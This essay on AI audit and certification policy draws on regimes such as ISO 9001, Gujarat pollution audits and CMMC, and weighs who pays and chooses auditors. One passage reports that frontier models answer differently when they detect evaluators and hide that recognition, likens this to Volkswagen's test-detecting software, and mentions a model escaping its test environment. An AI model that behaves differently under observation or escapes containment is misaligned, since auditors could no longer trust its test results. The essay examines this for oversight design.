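|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | Not specified | No report required |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nobody, though state rules would have governed the audits | The developer | Unredacted material, as needed | A redacted report |
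| SB 813 (early version) | State attorney general | The developer, from designated bodies | Depends on the certifier's approved plan | A yearly report by the certifier to state officials |
| UK roadmap | Undecided | The company seeking assurance | Guidance to follow | Not specified |
| AICPA and AIUC | US states license the accountants | The company seeking assurance | The company's controls, and tests of its agents | The certificate, while the SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers |

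The proposals disagree about licences and publication, but they all let the company under examination choose and pay.

### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing offers another way to deal with that problem, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the same client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

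The White House accord includes a board committee but no equivalent of the PCAOB. The committee may start too late to choose the auditor, because the companies only aim to have it meet by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring one. The delay matters less at a company whose board already has a safety committee, as OpenAI's does.

There is reasonable evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Only some countries allowed American inspectors to examine auditors there. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries were not randomly assigned to allow inspections, so other differences between them could explain part of this. But the result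 agrees with the Gujarat experiment and suggests that outside checks can help even if the client still pays the auditor.

A body that inspects AI auditors would need to test their work as well as read their files. It could repeat a sample of their tests on the same version of a model, or plant a known weakness in a monitoring system and see whether the auditor found it. Either would require the developer's cooperation, and probably a law to compel it. The body would also have to hire inspectors as skilled as the auditors, from the same small group of experts.

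### A market with six clients

Relying on fees from the companies being audited is a bigger problem for frontier auditing than for most certification, because there are few clients. A certifier of bolt makers with hundreds of customers can afford to lose one. If three specialist firms shared the accord's six signatories equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from these audits. A large accounting firm would be less exposed, but it might also want to sell consulting or tax advice to the developers it audits.

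Auditors' own careers create another conflict of interest. Many of the people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, and some may still own its shares or hope to return. ISO bars auditors from auditing a company within two years of advising it. That rule would be a useful minimum, but it does not cover shares or future jobs.

One alternative is to have the developers pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Meta has used something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms and which published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI companies, two days after the accord. Meta pays for the board through a trust so that it cannot simply withhold the money after an unwelcome decision, but it still decides whether to add more when the trust runs low.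 A fund with compulsory fees from every frontier developer would not have that weakness.

The fund could also assign auditors to companies at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. With only six signatories this would be cheap to organise, but it would require several qualified auditors, because with only two, a developer would have an even chance of getting the one it prefers. Developers might reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. They could be allowed to refuse one on security grounds, as long as someone else decided whether those grounds were genuine.

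## What the cases predict for AI assurance, and where the comparison fails

Certification has a long enough record in factories, computing and pollution control to suggest how it will work for AI. The table summarises the main cases and ends with two AI schemes already in use.

| Case | Object of the check | Checker | Payer | Outcome data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-Q-9858A | Contractors' quality programmes | Defence officials | Government | No comparison of failure rates | The Pentagon adopted ISO 9000 in 1994 but did not require certificates |
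| British defence suppliers | Quality systems | Ministry staff, later certifiers | Ministry, later suppliers | None published | The ministry required certificates but kept its right to inspect |
| ISO 9001 | Quality systems | Certifiers | Certified firm | Sales and profits, seldom product failures | More than a million users, with unclear effects on products |
| PIP breast implants | Quality system and design file | Notified body | Manufacturer | Only after the fraud | Auditors missed the wrong gel for seven years |
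| Gujarat | Factory pollution | Private auditors | Plants, or a central fund in the trial | Yes, in a randomised trial | False passes fell by about 80%, and pollution fell too |
| Common Criteria | Computer products | Commercial laboratories under government review | Vendor | No data on break-ins | Evaluators prompted fixes, and the scheme later turned to specified tests |
| CMMC | Contractors' cybersecurity | Contractors, with private assessors planned | Contractor | No comparison of incidents | The Pentagon suspended the third-party phase |
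| New York bias audits | Selection rates of hiring tools | Independent auditors | Usually the employer or vendor | Selection rates, not job performance | Students found 18 reports from 391 employers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Certifiers | Certified company | None yet | Probably a few hundred certificates |

Only the Gujarat trial ruled out selection effects when comparing outcomes, so predictions about what audits achieve depend heavily on one experiment. There is much more evidence on how certificates spread, but several of the cases it comes from are related. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, has the same structure as ISO 9001.

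The table also overrepresents failures, because a scandal produces court judgments while an audit that prevented an accident may leave no record. The UK government's CDEI noted that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where strict safety rules created a need for certification. Certification may have helped prevent accidents there, but those industries also have regulators who can ground an aircraft or close a plant.

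### Six predictions for 2030

The probabilities here are rough judgements that allow for the ways in which AI differs from manufactured goods.

| Prediction | Probability | Observation by the end of 2030 that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules will spread AI certificates before anyone shows that they help | 85% | ISO's latest survey counts fewer than 2,000 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, most holders report no pressure from customers, or good evidence of a benefit comes first |
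| A certificate will say less about its holder as more firms obtain it | 60% | Blind tests find at least as wide a gap between certified and uncertified suppliers in 2030 as in 2027 |
| Records and processes will improve more surely than safety | 80% | Most sound studies that measure both find equally clear gains in safety |
| Auditors chosen and paid by developers will report fewer faults than assigned ones | 85% | In a fair comparison, they report at least as many genuine faults |
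| Buyers with most at stake will keep their own inspectors | 90% | American or British defence rules accept a developer's own auditor in place of any government check |
| Failures will push schemes from documents towards tests | 65% | After public failures at certified AI companies, most of the schemes involved add no new tests |

Some of these predictions may remain untested. For example, nobody has announced a comparison of assigned and developer-paid AI auditors, and there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that somebody will complete one by 2030.

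### Certificates before evidence

BS 5750 spread after the British government promised to use standards in its own purchasing. In 1993, ministers declined to commission an independent evaluation. AI seems to be following the same path. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Such rules would benefit an industry that already exists. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* cites an estimate that the British AI assurance market was worth over £1 billion in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people.

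Evidence will probably take much longer to appear. The Basque study of ISO 9001 was published 15 years after the standard, and the main American study 18 years after it. At that pace, comparable research on ISO/IEC 42001 would be published around 2040.

Purchasing rules can also fail to spread certificates. The Pentagon refused to require ISO 9000 certificates and suspended the third-party phase of CMMC when there were too few assessors. However, certifiers can audit a company's AI management without the scarce skills needed to test a frontier model, so a shortage of assessors is less likely to stop ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from spreading.

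### What a common certificate tells a buyer

As in the earlier bolt example, a spreading certificate becomes less informative only if weak firms catch up with good ones.

There is weak evidence that ISO 9001 certification became less informative. Its cost fell substantially in four years, and companies that certified early seem to have gained more than those that certified later. AI may lower the cost further, because a language model can draft a plausible risk assessment and test plan in minutes. This saves the most money for a company that has never done the work these documents describe, although a good auditor would still ask to see the test results.

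Stricter rules for certifiers, such as ISO/IEC 42006, could prevent the decline. We can be only about 60% confident, because none of the ISO 9001 evidence directly measures how well a certificate separated good firms from weak ones over time.

### Better records, less certain safety

In Gujarat, reports became far more accurate and the worst plants polluted less, but the share of readings actually within the limit hardly rose. The Californian study of ISO 9001 found only a slight fall in injury rates, but it did not measure whether record-keeping improved.

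The prediction has good counterexamples. Common Criteria evaluators reportedly prompted two or three fixes per product, the emotion-recognition developers built a more accurate model, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after outside researchers attacked it. In each case somebody tested the system itself, so the prediction is more likely to hold for audits of management than for audits that include serious testing.

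The prediction could also come true only because accidents are harder to count than records. A scheme that improved safety and records equally might seem to have improved only the records. A fair test would include only studies with enough data on failures to detect a gain in safety.

### Who chooses the auditor

The Gujarat experiment and the records of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits suggest that auditors report fewer problems when the audited company pays. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The difference between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Auditors of frontier developers would be in a similar position because they would have so few possible clients.

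Assigned auditors could still report fewer faults if they were worse at finding them. They might need months to learn how a developer works, and its staff might tell them less. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers would plant the same known faults in a system and give both groups equal time and access.

Independence also depends on more than audit fees. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members share staff, board members and donors. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a charitable movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

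Bak-Coleman thinks claims that AI may destroy humanity are the work of cranks, so he was unlikely to trust these organisations. Still, the overlap is a problem for a scheme that assigns auditors at random, because auditors with the same background may overlook the same things. They would not necessarily be lenient, since donors who worry about catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, although staff who hope to work for a developer might prefer reassuring ones.

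### Buyers that keep their own inspectors

The Pentagon adopted ISO 9000 but kept its own auditors, and the British Ministry of Defence kept the right to enter its suppliers' premises even after it began to require certificates. Government assessors were also meant to carry out the assessments at the top level of CMMC.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in nine other auditing regimes, which cover aircraft, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the information was secret, checking was expensive and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For radio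 equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors.

Keeping inspectors does not guarantee that products are inspected. The British ministry halved its quality assurance staff, and at one F-35 supplier the American contract agency had no evidence that it was doing the product checks delegated to it. In addition, the people with the most at stake in AI systems, such as patients and job applicants, are often not the buyers.

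### From documents to tests

After the PIP scandal, the EU required surprise audits in which notified bodies test samples of the product. The Common Criteria schemes also moved from long design documents to specified tests. The CDEI found that scandals had helped cause structural change in the certification of sustainable products, though not necessarily a move towards testing.

The Pentagon's earlier experience counts against the prediction, because in the 1950s the Air Force moved the other way, from inspecting products to controlling processes. Officials running an AI scheme could reasonably make the same choice if a failure resulted from bad management decisions rather than a fault in the model.

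Tests also cost more. Stein and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence on an AI developer's quality system would take one to three people between two and eight weeks. They estimate that a full attempt by experts to make one model do something dangerous would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. After a scandal, the people running an underfunded scheme may find it easier to ask for another document than to add a test.

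### How AI differs from bolts and implants

A bolt in a warehouse will usually be the same next month, but a developer can change a model, its safeguards or the software around it overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Similarly, the CDEI noticed that more detailed cybersecurity certificates tend to go out of date sooner. Frequent changes therefore favour audits of procedures, whose findings stay valid longer, and strengthen the prediction that records will improve more surely than safety. Their effect on the move towards tests is mixed, because test results expire quickly but a computer can repeat many model tests overnight, whereas a bolt maker has to break more bolts.

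Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with legal limits, but nobody has agreed on a similar limit for how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. The right limit would also depend on the users. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by the advocacy group Fathom, quotes an expert who thinks that marketing the same product to children instead of adults would "completely change the game".

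The lack of a specification makes management certificates more likely to spread first, because companies can get them without an agreed pass mark for their products. It also gives lenient auditors more room to approve doubtful results, which strengthens the prediction about who pays. But honest auditors will also disagree more often, so leniency will be harder to prove. The move towards tests becomes less likely, at least until somebody decides what the tests should require.

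A model may also behave differently when somebody tests it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to, even on the same task. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length with people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

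Some manufactured goods have this problem too. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, and an investigator could find the instructions in the software. But a model might learn something similar without anyone at the AI company intending it. This possibility weakens the case for expecting tests to improve safety, even if failures lead schemes to rely more on them. An unannounced visit may also not be enough, because the model could recognise the test itself.

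Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this cannot reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors probably need both sampling, which would show how a model usually behaves, and deliberate testing, which could explore dangerous situations that users have not yet created.

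There are also few frontier developers. Stein and colleagues assume a market of six, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. The usual index of market concentration, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 1,875 for this market and 1,500 for American nuclear power. Auditors with few clients depend more on each one, which strengthens the prediction about payment. Government inspection also becomes more practical, because officials would have only a handful of companies to cover. If all six obtain the same certificate, buyers cannot use it to choose among them.

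The small number of developers makes it harder to learn whether audits prevent the worst harms. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of no catastrophe in four years is 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%. If audits halve the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 89%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that audits halve the risk should raise that to only 53% after four years without a catastrophe.

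Because the harms are rare, audits of frontier developers will very likely spread before anyone can show that they prevent catastrophes. This rarity also strengthens the prediction about records and safety, because a real reduction in risk could go undetected for decades. Near misses would provide some evidence, as they do in aviation. If a model breaks out of its test environment without causing damage, we learn something about the chance of a worse escape, although we may not know how the two are related.

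### Lessons from two earlier comparisons

The CDEI drew six lessons from its interviews with certification experts:

- Certification depends on the standards, rules and markets around it.
- It needs a broad community of people with the right skills.
- Schemes must be robust but still able to change.
- Good schemes are transparent, adaptable and compatible across borders.
- Consumers and affected people should help to shape them.
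- Their operators should keep monitoring and improving them.

These are sensible, but they are based on opinions about what works, not on measured results. AI certification has already departed from the first lesson. In 2023 the CDEI doubted that voluntary AI certification was ready, because many of the standards were unfinished, but companies soon began buying ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The lesson about community also needs qualifying, because although AI auditors need to share knowledge, PIP's auditors became too close to the company they were checking. The CDEI warns of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers and suggests removing poor performers, but it does not discuss who should pay the certifiers. The threat of removal may also be weak, as it apparently was for Common Criteria laboratories.

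Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, such as those in which auditors examine a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and simpler tests under public oversight. The defence cases support this division. In a country such as the United States, it might require hundreds of government staff.

Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume a regime is effective when its auditors suit the risks. Their scoring also leaves AI's position very uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3 that combines risk, secrecy, cost and similar factors, credit ratings scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could therefore use the same method to defend a mostly private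 audit system.

They also classify the defence contracting market as highly concentrated. That may be true of the companies that build fighter aircraft, but CMMC covered more than 100,000 companies. A government might be able to inspect a few frontier developers itself, but not all the businesses that build products on their models.

### What better schemes would cost

A common fund that pays auditors and assigns them to developers would remove much of the incentive to please a client. It would be costly, since audit fees in Gujarat nearly doubled. It would also still need back-checks. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

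Auditors need access to staff as well as to models and files. Chiodo observes that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, these evaluators could see how people behave between formal audits, but they may find it hard to criticise staff if they share an office and social life with them.

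Regular rotation would reduce that risk but lose some knowledge. Deciding what to publish is harder. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. A neutral referee with security clearance could decide disputed cases, though this would add expense and delay.

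Somebody should also repeat part of the auditors' work without telling them which part. If a set of expert tests takes one person 10 to 100 months, repeating a fifth of it would take 2 to 20 months, which is a lot of time when skilled testers are scarce.

A clear statement of scope would cost much less. Every certificate could list the company sites, model versions and settings that the auditor examined, the tests and their pass marks, and what the audit left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A developer might then lose a valid certificate after a harmless update, so the conditions would need to allow small changes. Readers could still ignore the details, so a short summary on the certificate would help.

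Schemes should collect data on outcomes from the start. These could include serious incidents, near misses, faults that auditors found, and how long companies took to fix those faults. Publishing raw counts for each company could discourage companies from looking for problems, because those that look hard will report more of them. The CDEI warns about perverse incentives of this kind. Blind tests by an outside body would provide a fairer comparison but add to the cost.

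Governments could learn more by choosing at random which suppliers must meet a requirement first. Suppose a government wants 600 suppliers of AI software to obtain certificates over three years, and a lottery selects the 200 that go first. If 10% of suppliers normally have a serious failure in a year and certification halves the rate, we would expect about 10 failures among the 200 certified suppliers (5%) and 40 among the 400 still waiting (10%). Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. The lottery would delay protection for some customers, but so would any phased scheme. A lottery would not work for a group as small as six frontier developers, so regulators would have to rely on near misses, planted faults and repeated tests.
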